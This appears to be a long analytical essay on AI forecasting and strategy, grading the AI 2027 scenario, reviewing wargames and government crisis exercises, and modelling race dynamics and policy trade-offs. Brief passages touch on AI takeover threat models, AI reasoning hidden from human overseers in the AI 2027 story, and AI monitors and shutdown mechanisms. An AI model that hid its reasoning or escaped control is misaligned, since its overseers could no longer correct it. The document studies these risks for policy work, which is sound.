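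The overall score depends on the averaging method. Counting all 15 individual predictions equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but seven of them concerned computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Grouping the predictions by subject first gives between 58 and 66 per cent. To its credit, the group chose this lower range as its main result. It also found an error in a graph it had published. The length of coding task that AI could finish 80 per cent of the time was growing at 1.04 times the pace implied by the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the published graph. Some of the qualitative successes were easy, since the description of how companies train their models was already true when the scenario came out.

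At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an event that the story places 21 months after publication would happen after about 32 months. The rise from automated coding to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. The group also expected growth in computing power to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Forecasts that keep moving

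The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and found reality moving at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. They had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so this result is not directly comparable with the earlier 65 per cent. They judged the scenario's account of mid-2026 to be less accurate, because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort and the leading American companies had not become as secure as the fictional one.

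On 5 November METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported that development at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. On that measure, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones.

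Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up that large by November. Suppose a report like METR's had a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the speed-up was real and a 10 per cent chance if it was not. Someone who fully trusted the 4 per cent should then have raised it to only

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.6}{0.04 \times 0.6 + 0.96 \times 0.1} = 0.20.$$

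The forecasters moved much further than that, so they evidently did not fully trust their own model. If METR is right, the model was wrong, and they are still unsure why.

That is hard for outsiders to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He thinks many people are making changes they should have made months ago, and that some are now going too far.

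Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have been measuring the wrong thing. Companies' data on their own research suggest that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for badly specified tasks. He estimates that *AI 2027* overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. The scenario's creators based their figures on METR's tidier test tasks and warned that real work might differ, as Naam acknowledges. If both measures doubled every four months, a hundredfold gap would mean that performance on real tasks lagged by about seven doublings, or a little over two years. But Naam finds that real-world progress at OpenAI is much slower than that, so the gap is widening.

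*AI 2027* has predicted revenue fairly well and some benchmarks poorly, and there is no result yet on its main claim. Its scores are also weak evidence of whether governments would behave as they do in the story. The disappointing mid-2026 chapter was largely about what China and the companies' security teams would do, which can't be predicted from trends in computing power.

### A timeline that was fast on purpose

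The designers of Intelligence Rising underestimated how fast AI would advance. In the first structured version, built in 2019, they deliberately made AI advance faster than their own median estimates because they wanted players to see that progress might be quicker than expected. The short timeline also kept the political setting familiar. By 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues admitted "to our chagrin" that the sped-up timeline had been closer to events than their real estimate.

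The designers knew the field well, but the fast timeline they had exaggerated for teaching proved more accurate than their sincere estimate. This is more a reason to doubt expert judgement than to trust the game. They do not publish a dated list of milestones that would show how much closer the fast version came. If AI had stalled in 2020, the same choice would have looked foolish. Since sincere estimates have been both too fast and too slow, a designer would do better to run the same game at two or three speeds and see which of the players' decisions change.

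### Vietnam, New Orleans and two flu exercises

Governments have rehearsed many other crises, some of which later happened. When a disaster follows an exercise, the organisers may have failed to foresee something important, or they may have foreseen it and been ignored.

In 1964, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff ran two war games, SIGMA I and SIGMA II, on whether bombing North Vietnam would make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Some players were close to the real decision, including McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser. In the games, bombing did not break the North's will, and the US came under pressure to send troops. President Johnson began sustained bombing in March 1965 anyway. North Vietnam kept fighting, and by the end of 1968 more than half a million American troops were in the South. The players had foreseen the main problem, so this was mostly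 a failure to act on the results. Officials had some excuse, because Americans had played the North Vietnamese, and a game alone could not show that they had played them correctly.

In July 2004, federal, state and local planners spent about a week working out how to respond to Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans. They expected more than 60,000 deaths and huge numbers of stranded residents, and they drafted plans for rescue and shelter. Follow-up work fell behind schedule, partly for lack of money, and the plans were unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005. Most of the city flooded and tens of thousands of people were stranded. Official counts of the dead range from about 1,400 to 1,800, so the planners overestimated deaths more than thirtyfold, partly because far more residents left in time than they had assumed. They also expected water to flow over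 the flood defences but did not plan for the defences to collapse, as many did. The exercise was a poor forecast of deaths, but it correctly showed that the authorities were not able to look after a flooded city.

Exercise Cygnus tested the UK's response to severe pandemic flu over three days in October 2016, with about 950 participants. Its report concluded that the country's plans could not cope with the extreme demands of such a pandemic, and social care was one of the weak points. The report made 22 detailed recommendations, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the government had completed only eight of them by June 2020, partly because officials had moved to preparing for a no-deal Brexit.

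Carrying out all 22 would not have been enough. The Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The UK's strategy dated from 2011, was designed for flu, and focused on coping with the spread of a disease instead of preventing it. Cygnus began after the virus had already spread widely, so players had no reason to question that approach. A smaller exercise in February 2016, called Alice, gave a more relevant warning because it used a coronavirus and raised the question of quarantine, but little came of it. The government therefore failed both to foresee the kind of disease and to fix weaknesses it already knew about from Cygnus.

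The US health department ran the Crimson Contagion exercise from January to August 2019. In its scenario, tourists brought a new flu virus home from China, and 110 million Americans fell ill, of whom 586,000 died. Federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, and states could not get the equipment they needed. Officials drafted a report in October. Covid-19 appeared in China about two months later, and many of the same problems followed in the US, where more than a million people eventually died. The organisers had again chosen flu, but they foresaw the confusion and shortages well. The country could not have rebuilt its stocks of equipment in two months, so the failure to act lay mostly in the years before the exercise, when reviews had already found similar gaps.

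These cases are famous because the rehearsed disaster happened, which makes exercises seem better at predicting disasters than they are. If governments rehearse 100 disasters and each has a 5 per cent chance of happening within two years, about five will happen in that time, and the exercises for those five will look like predictions. The cases are better evidence that exercises can expose weaknesses, since players can find a missing plan whether or not the disaster happens. They also show that finding a weakness does not guarantee that anyone will fix it.

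### Why simulations go wrong

Adding details to a story can only make it less likely, but people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the US and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the US and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, even though the first event includes every case of the second.

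Eli Lifland, one of the creators of *AI 2027*, accepts this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says that vague claims are more likely to be true but that working through specific hypotheses in detail is valuable, even when they are unlikely. Detail also makes a scenario possible to grade, since nobody could have measured actual progress at 65 per cent of the predicted pace if the scenario had predicted only that AI would improve quickly. These are good reasons to write the scenario, but a minister who reads it once and remembers only the ending could still be misled. Giving a probability for each major development would help.

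Designers also build their assumptions into the result, and agreement between methods can hide this. In August 2026, Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when three ways of estimating when AI would automate coding gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. By November they had abandoned the forecast. Publishing a model at least gets its assumptions written down, but a game does this less fully because the facilitator makes dozens of rulings that nobody records.

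Players usually choose to take part, so people who already worry about AI are overrepresented. Pollsters deal with a similar problem by giving more weight to the groups they have too few of. Suppose teams of worried players sign a treaty in 60 per cent of games and other teams in 20 per cent, and a quarter of real governments are worried. The adjusted estimate is

$$0.25 \times 60 + 0.75 \times 20 = 30 \text{ per cent}.$$

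At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included players who worked on AI or were training to, so at most four games without experts or enthusiasts are available for comparison. Real decisions would involve experts, so people who run these games can argue that informed players are the right ones. But a president's many advisers who have never thought about AI takeover would also influence those decisions.

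The players also cannot act as a mind more capable than their own, as Steven Adler pointed out after playing the AI. They can still judge some outcomes, just as a club chess player can confidently predict who will win a game against a grandmaster without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. A human playing a superintelligence can show that a plan fails even against human-level cunning, but a win for the defenders is much weaker evidence, because a more capable AI might have beaten them. Organisers can partly compensate by giving the AI's role to a team, letting that team read the other players' notes and allowing it more time, though nobody knows how large an advantage would be enough.

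### Could a simulated race start a real one?

Some critics fear that rehearsing a race makes one more likely. RAND's model of two countries shows how this could happen. In the earlier example where the danger of racing costs each country 20, each can expect 60 if both stay slow and 40 if both race. If only one races, it can expect 56 and the slow one 24. If a country thinks its rival will stay slow with probability $t$, staying slow is better when

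$$60t + 24(1-t) \geq 56t + 40(1-t), \quad \text{which means} \quad t \geq 0.8.$$

A government that is 85 per cent sure of its rival's restraint will hold back. If a vivid scenario about a Chinese or American sprint lowers its confidence to 75 per cent, the government will race, even though the rival has done nothing.

The same scenario can also make leaders more afraid of the technology. If it raises their estimate of the danger from 20 to 30, the trust they need in a rival before holding back falls to about 53 per cent, so a government that is 75 per cent sure of its rival will hold back after all. The effect of a race scenario therefore depends on whether readers learn more about the rival or about the danger.

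*AI 2027* could make the events it describes more likely or less likely. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains why a country that expects to come second in the AI race might consider attacking the leader's data centres. An official in either country could take that as a reason to prepare for the worst. But the scenario also shows companies letting their AI systems reason in a form that humans cannot read, which leads to disaster in one ending. The essay expresses the hope that researchers facing the same choice will remember the story and decide differently. If they did, the forecast would be less accurate, but the scenario would still have been worth writing.

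History hints that rehearsing or depicting a disaster may either raise or lower the risk of it happening. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. A month earlier, President Reagan had watched *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. He later signed an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union, though the film was at most one influence among many.

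Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI. A researcher could do so by asking officials, before and after an exercise, how likely they think a rival is to race and how dangerous they think racing is. Players who have only seen races may conclude that there is no alternative. In the meantime, organisers could reduce that risk by including at least one version in which restraint succeeds.

### A study that could settle more of this

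Nearly all the replies above depend on comparisons that no one has made. A good study would start with several teams of designers who disagree about AI and work separately. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027, so its writer would suit the sceptical team. If the sceptics' game also ended in a race, it would be much harder to attribute that result to the designers.

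Each team would then vary one rule at a time. In almost every game of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy its AI a chance to delay for safety, and according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team took it. One possible reason is that the game ends soon afterwards. The study could test this by continuing half the games for two more rounds, randomly assigning players to the two versions, and having observers who do not know its purpose record what happens.

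Suppose 10 per cent of teams would delay in the short version and 40 per cent in the long one. The researchers would need about 32 games of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With ten players and four hours a game, that is about 2,560 player hours to test a single rule. Intelligence Rising took almost four years to reach 43 games, so the study would need a large budget. Researchers could use language-model agents to help choose which rules are worth testing on people.

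To test how well the method predicts real events, the designers would record probabilities for them before the first game. The events might include a leading company delaying a release over safety within a year, or the US and China agreeing on inspections. The designers would then grade each forecast with a Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. If an event never happened, someone who gave it 90 per cent would score 0.81, and someone who gave it 60 per cent would score 0.36. A group of forecasters who had not played would answer the same questions, to show whether playing improves forecasts. A year of events can show that a method does worse than guessing, though it cannot validate a forecast for 2035.

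A separate comparison is needed to test whether exercises improve decisions. Researchers could take 40 city governments, run an AI crisis exercise in a random half, and give the other half a written briefing that takes just as long to study. A year later, inspectors would present all 40 with an unfamiliar crisis and check which plans existed, who was responsible for them and how well they worked. The delay matters because officials can accept an exercise's recommendations in the first week and still not have carried them out years later, as happened with Cygnus.

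## Which trade-offs are unavoidable?

A trade-off, such as one between speed and safety, is unavoidable only if no feasible option offers more of both. Even a good study could show only how players handle the trade-off. It could not show that real governments face it, because the designer might have left out an option that improves both.

Suppose a government wants developers to test AI models before release. It wants the tests to catch serious faults and to finish quickly, and it has four rules to choose from. The figures are invented.

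| Rule | Delay | Serious faults caught | Delay with a faster tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short test | 3 weeks | 40% | 1 week |
| Standard test | 6 weeks | 60% | 2 weeks |
| Thorough test | 12 weeks | 75% | 4 weeks |
| Paperwork review by two agencies | 9 weeks | 50% | 9 weeks |

The paperwork review is a mistake, since the standard test catches more faults in less time. Among the other three rules, the government can catch more faults only by waiting longer. Economists call a set of unbeaten options like this a frontier.

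A new technology can move the frontier. With a tool that runs the tests three times as fast, a country that used the standard test can switch to the thorough one and still finish sooner. Institutions can also move the frontier without new technology. If three countries each require the same six-week test, one after another, a developer waits 18 weeks. An agreement to accept one another's results cuts the wait to six. Governments still have to choose between speed and thoroughness afterwards, but they have better options.

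Leaders who know the frontier still have to choose among the options. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) argues that catastrophic, irreversible risks should rule out some strategies altogether, rather than simply being weighed against leaders' duties to their own citizens. Leaders should make trade-offs only among the strategies that remain. A minister who found anything below 60 per cent intolerable would reject the short test before considering delay.

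Some trade-offs follow from logic. A treaty cannot both bind a government and leave it free to withdraw, and no invention will change that. Others exist only because of the methods now available, such as when an inspector has to see a company's secrets to check whether it is breaking a rule. Others exist only in a simulation, because the designer wrote them into the rules.

Whether a trade-off is unavoidable also depends on who is choosing. In the example of the two loyal advisers, neither state can do better than racing if it acts alone, but the two can slow down together, and both would gain.

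### Speed against safety checks

Mathematical models, wargames and experiments all show rivals giving up safety to gain speed, but much of this agreement comes from their rules. In Armstrong's model, safety is subtracted directly from a team's score. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players moved one step when they chose safe development and 1.5 when they chose unsafe development. Over an average game of nine rounds, always choosing unsafe development took a player 13.5 steps, compared with 9 for always choosing safe development. Unsafe development also earned more in every round, whatever the opponent did, but the risk of disaster grew with the share of unsafe rounds.

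*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes language models playing a race with the same payoffs. The two studies can show how people and AI models respond to a conflict between speed and safety, but neither is evidence that the conflict exists.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. In this model, rivals cut alignment work to the minimum if it slows the growth of their capability. Otherwise, the rivalry gives them no reason to cut it.

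Some people doubt that caution has to be a handicap. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management are core parts of a competitive national strategy. Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, makes a related argument about ordinary software in a personal essay, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He argues that if AI makes coding almost free, programmers will no longer have to choose between fixing bugs and adding features. Companies neglect security partly because fixing bugs takes time away from new features, and Donald Knuth froze the features of his typesetting program TeX in 1990 to make it nearly free of bugs.

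Part of AI safety may work the same way, since a model that follows instructions reliably is also a better product. But with current methods, part of the trade-off is real, because some checks take time even if they cost little. Finding out how a model behaves over a month of use takes a month, and a rival can release its own model in that time.

Faster safety research would ease the trade-off between speed and safety, though perhaps not enough to end a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed between zero and one, while safety advances at a fixed rate within that range. Faster safety progress makes it easier for the firms to slow down together. But when the hazard grows linearly, racing remains a possible equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Each firm therefore still needs some assurance that the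 other will slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites other work in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

### Central control against wide distribution

Barak mainly argues that a remedy for one danger can worsen another. People who fear misuse or rogue AI want to restrict access to the best models and the research behind them, while those who fear that a small group will seize power want to spread AI widely and make companies and governments more transparent.

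He illustrates this with a story. Job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and bans the general release of all new models, so only AI laboratories and national security agencies can use the best systems. Rumours spread about how powerful these systems are. China stops releasing open models and starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. The ban may have made another terrorist attack less likely, but it helped bring on a war.

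Barak offers this as a rough outline, not a forecast. He leans towards wide distribution, and his employer sells access to AI, although he says the opinions are his own. The philosopher William MacAskill finds a similar conflict in *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025). A country far ahead of its rivals can slow down at the dangerous moment without being overtaken, but a single leader also makes autocracy more likely. MacAskill therefore prefers that a coalition of democracies share the lead, or that several companies share power within the leading country.

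Written scenarios and mathematical models both show the trade-off. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* describes open-weight models as a protection against concentrated power, but one that requires strong defences against misuse. The report sorts its scenarios partly by whether control is central or dispersed, so the contrast is partly a product of its design. The mathematical models cover racing instead of misuse. In Armstrong's model, adding teams usually increases the danger, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed. Because the scenarios and the mathematical models support the trade-off for different reasons, their agreement here is more informative than their agreement about speed and safety.

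A government can control how fast AI advances without limiting its use to a few people. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research and also spread power across more companies and countries. Barak, who is wary of pauses, was pleasantly surprised by this.

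How wide access to AI affects safety depends on the threat. In cybersecurity, Barak expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, because a small hospital could afford an AI security team that works all night. Wide access would then improve both safety and equality. He is less sure about biological weapons. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think such weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. If they are right, giving everyone the best models will remain dangerous until someone finds better defences. It would also mean that the players in RAND's Viral Uplift exercises were too optimistic in preferring resilience to containment.

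Monitoring could soften the trade-off. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who wants to misuse an American model. If the worst outcome is a refusal, he may as well try. If the model refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests, he has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer in 20 independent attempts. But if monitors also detect each attempt with a probability of 30 per cent, he has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of making all 20 unnoticed. Detection would worry him more than refusal, because it could expose his whole plan. But a company can monitor him only if it runs the model on its own computers, not if he has downloaded the weights.

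### Openness against security

In Armstrong's model, races are safest when nobody knows any team's capability, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites work in which hidden capabilities do harm. The two results are compatible because Armstrong's teams have no agreement to keep, while firms trying to hold a common pace need to know whether their rivals are doing the same. Both results come from mathematical models of AI competition, so they are not fully independent. Games are of little help here because their designers decide how easy it is to steal research.

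Barnett and Scher describe a version of this trade-off that arises if countries hold back one another's AI by threatening sabotage. Each project's security then has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere, which would be hard to engineer deliberately.

Plan A replaces spying with inspection. The US and China would trace existing chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia, and the planners estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent. According to *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, both countries would then move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can visit. The monitoring equipment would take another one to two years to develop, but money is not the main obstacle. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, summarising a podcast on the plan, give an estimate that the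 equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre, or \$10 million to \$100 million for one that costs \$10 billion.

If the estimate is right, the traced chips outnumber the missing ones by about 66 to 1, so a secret project would have far less computing power. But Plan A also calls for AI developers to share all their research. *total research transparency would be nice* gives the reason in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that." A secret project could use the same research, despite having few chips. Sharing everything is therefore safest if a dangerous system can only be built with an enormous data centre, and much less safe if a clever method makes a small one enough.

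Inspection logically requires a country to reveal only whether it is keeping the agreement. How much more it has to reveal depends on the available tools. Barak points out that an AI monitor overseeing a country's own government could read far more classified material than any human overseer, because its operators can erase its memory afterwards. An AI treaty inspector could likewise read everything in a data centre, report only whether the country is complying, and then have its memory erased.

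Barak applies similar reasoning to customers' privacy. A company that keeps no record of conversations protects its users from surveillance but may miss someone designing a weapon. He would let AI monitors, but not humans, read the records, under strict rules about what the monitors may report.

Both uses require people to trust the monitor. Two rival governments would each suspect the other of hiding something in the monitor's code, and they would have to agree on what it should look for. The monitor could also give a wrong answer, even if it revealed no secrets. Barak notes that alignment research can be hard to distinguish from research that makes AI more capable, and that developers might disguise training as ordinary use.

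### Binding commitments against the freedom to correct them

Governments that sign an agreement before they understand advanced AI may later find they agreed to the wrong thing. But if they can leave as soon as they change their minds, their rivals have little reason to rely on them. This trade-off between flexibility and credibility is logically unavoidable, although governments can choose how much of each they want.

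MacAskill recommends commitments with an explicit end date, after which a law or institution lapses unless renewed. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. The period could also depend on how much computing people have done. Suppose a treaty ends once the world's AI computing power has grown tenfold. If computing power doubles every two years, the treaty lasts more than six and a half years. If it doubles every six months, governments are likely to have more to reconsider, and the treaty ends after about 20 months.

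His main historical example is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the US to join. However, a country that left an AI agreement might threaten the survival of the other members, which was not a risk when a country left Intelsat. The trade-off may therefore be real for AI, even though a permanent treaty binds nobody if nobody signs it.

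An end date can also encourage states to race before it arrives. If the two states in the earlier game know which round is the last, both race in that round, because neither can punish the other afterwards. Since both expect this, the threat of future punishment no longer restrains them in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real governments are seldom that calculating, but they might well start preparing to race as the deadline approached. It is probably better to keep the old terms in force until members agree on new ones, though this lets any member that likes the old terms delay the talks.

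Simulations provide little evidence about any of this. The firms in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* keep to fixed shares of research, and the countries in RAND's longer game keep to one pace, so neither can change course. A four-hour wargame usually ends before a treaty has been in force for long. The closest example is the Centre for Future Generations' scenario "Unstable pause", in which a ban on releases backfires, but its writers chose that outcome. The evidence therefore comes mostly from history and logic.

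Barnett and Scher avoid part of the problem by proposing an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. Governments would build it now and decide later whether to use it. They admit that someone could abuse it for authoritarian ends. An agreement can also favour whoever is ahead when it begins. Barak compares a pause to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entrenched the advantage of countries that had tested nuclear weapons before it. An end date would be one of the more attractive clauses for countries without a leading AI company.

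### Fast adoption against adjustment

CIGI's workshop warned that countries adopting AI slowly could decline economically and militarily, while excessive adoption could gradually push humans out of decision-making. In one of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, growth is substantial but many workers lose their jobs. RAND's economic games and Korinek and Suh's equations produce similar results. The methods differ, but all are based on the expectation that AI will replace workers faster than new work appears for them, so their agreement mostly shows the consequences of that expectation.

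Barak thinks the growth could pay for much of the adjustment, including a larger safety net and a smaller deficit. Suppose fast adoption adds 200 a year to company profits and costs displaced workers 150 in wages, while slow adoption adds 60 and costs them 20. A 75 per cent tax on the 200 would replace the lost wages in full and leave owners 50 better off. Slow adoption with full compensation would leave owners 40 better off, so in money terms fast adoption with the tax is at least as good for everyone. Without the tax or compensation, workers lose 130 more from fast adoption than from slow.

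A tax system can therefore remove much of this trade-off, but only in countries that can tax the profits. Money also does not restore people's bargaining power, which was Kulveit and colleagues' concern. Barak expects democracies to respond to widespread hardship because voters will insist on it, and says they will respond better if they think about it in advance. His argument assumes that voters will still be able to influence their governments when the hardship comes.

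Giving people enough time to adjust is harder. A 50-year-old accountant cannot retrain in a month, even with a generous grant. MacAskill mentions rules requiring humans to supervise robots' work. These would delay full automation but sacrifice some output. Governments could, however, set different speeds for different uses of AI. Barak worries that a backlash could stop self-driving cars and medical AI while armies adopt autonomous weapons even faster. A government could instead try to hold back autonomous weapons while letting self-driving cars and medical AI spread.

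### Halt, race or ride it out?

Any overall strategy for AI has to settle several of these trade-offs at once. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, compare four. In the one they favour, countries build the Off Switch and then halt the most advanced AI work, perhaps for decades. In a US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. Light-Touch continues roughly today's arrangement with private companies, and under Threat of Sabotage, countries deter one another from getting too far ahead. They rate how much of each risk every strategy involves:

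| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship. On these ratings, the Halt does at least as well as every other strategy on all four risks, so choosing it involves no trade-off among those risks. Its drawbacks, which are listed separately, are that it is hard to implement, incomplete as a strategy and slow to bring the benefits of AI. If the table also rated ease of implementation and speed, Light-Touch would do best on both.

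Barnett and Scher's ratings are their own judgements, and they list the assumptions that critics may reject: that alignment is hard, that a long halt is politically and technically possible, and that superintelligence would probably cause extinction whichever country built it. If alignment were easy, the National Project's risk of losing control would fall sharply, but its risks of war and dictatorship would remain. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. If that is right, the rating for sabotage also looks generous, because a threat that nobody believes would not slow AI down.

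Feasibility matters as much as the ratings. Plan A is milder than a long halt, but according to Rodriguez and Cox, its planners give it or something like it only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo still sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe if it does. Suppose the chance of a deal is 10 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe without one is 50 per cent, a figure invented for this example. Trying for a deal then lowers the overall risk to

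$$0.1 \times 15 + 0.9 \times 50 = 46.5 \text{ per cent}.$$

If a failed attempt left the world less prepared and raised the risk without a deal to 54 per cent, the overall risk would be 50.1 per cent, slightly higher than if no one had tried. People who favour a halt therefore need to explain what would happen if the attempt failed.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, RAND's Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that any good outcome requires two things. Humans need an arrangement for living alongside AI that lets them keep meaningful agency, and the world needs a security architecture that keeps rivals stable enough to build that arrangement. On this view, security among states and human control over AI support each other. Barnett and Scher partly agree, because they expect a halt to reduce the risk of both war and loss of control.

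Barnett and Scher disagree with Predd and colleagues about whether coexistence can come before alignment. Barnett and Scher argue that people should not try to live alongside superintelligence until researchers have solved alignment, and that every path without an eventual halt is unacceptably dangerous. Predd and colleagues set two requirements, neither of which is a halt. If alignment is as hard as Barnett and Scher believe, institutions for coexistence could be useless by the time they were ready. If it is easier, a halt of several decades would deprive many people of the medicines and wealth that AI might have brought.

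Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation of the RAND paper for a centre at Fudan University, finds its account of shared interests most striking. In that account, the US and China both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". A leader who doubts that AI will ever take over can still accept that aim, so it is a broader basis for talks than the fear of extinction. But a leader who expects the other country to take away its self-determination could treat the same aim as a reason to race.

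In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the US to make its AI industry more resilient, prepare to counter hostile uses of AI and keep its long-term options open, rather than try to win the race or limit its pace. This avoids having to negotiate a halt, but it relies on defences keeping up with attacks. Barnett and Scher doubt that they will, especially against biological weapons. Trials of virus detection and protective equipment could help settle that question, and governments can run them without winning or stopping a race.

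## What can be settled in advance, and what cannot?

Trials of virus detection are no-regret actions. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* says that researchers at RAND are also looking for such actions. Most preparations are riskier, because they use resources now and help only if a particular event happens.

Suppose a government fears that a foreign state will steal the weights of a leading AI model. Making the developer's computers harder to break into is a no-regret action, since it also keeps out ordinary thieves. A contingency plan would set out who investigates a theft and who warns the banks and hospitals. The government could also make a triggered commitment, which is a promise to act if a stated event occurs. For example, it could pass a law that suspends training at any company whose weights are stolen until inspectors approve its security. Or it could keep an option open by paying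 for equipment that lets it shut down a data centre quickly, without promising to use it.

Officials can drop a contingency plan if it no longer makes sense when the time comes, whereas a triggered commitment is meant to stop them from changing their minds. An option leaves the decision until later but still costs money. For example, suppose shutdown equipment costs 5 and there is a 20 per cent chance of an emergency in which it would save 60. The equipment is worth 12 on average, so the government should buy it, even though there is an 80 per cent chance that it will go unused and probably be criticised as a waste.

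### Choosing without knowing the future

In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, a vice president there, warns against choosing whichever policy is best for the most likely future. A crash programme like the Manhattan Project makes sense if the only aim is to lead, but it might spur China to race. A moratorium deals with rogue AI but might let China get ahead.

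The table compares these two policies with a third, using invented scores in which higher is better. A policy's regret in a scenario is the best score available there minus the policy's own score. For example, if AI is hard to control, the crash programme scores 0 and the moratorium has the best score, 80, so the crash programme's regret is 80.

| Policy | Fast progress, AI easy to control (50% likely) | Fast progress, AI hard to control (30%) | Progress stalls (20%) | Largest regret |
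|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 100 | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Moratorium | 30 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Stronger defences, with no race and no halt | 75 | 50 | 80 | 30 |

The crash programme is the best choice for a government that plans for the most likely scenario. Stronger defences minimise the largest possible regret and also have the best average score, at 68.5 against 60 for the crash programme and 53 for the moratorium. But a government that puts the chance of easily controlled AI above about 63 per cent should choose the crash programme, which then has the best average if the other two scenarios keep their relative odds.

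The result also depends heavily on the score of 50 given to defences in the middle column. If defences hardly help against AI that nobody can control, and score 5 there instead, their largest regret rises to 75. The regret rule then favours the moratorium, while the crash programme has the best average. Much of the disagreement between people who want to halt AI and people who want to build defences is about how much defences would help in this case.

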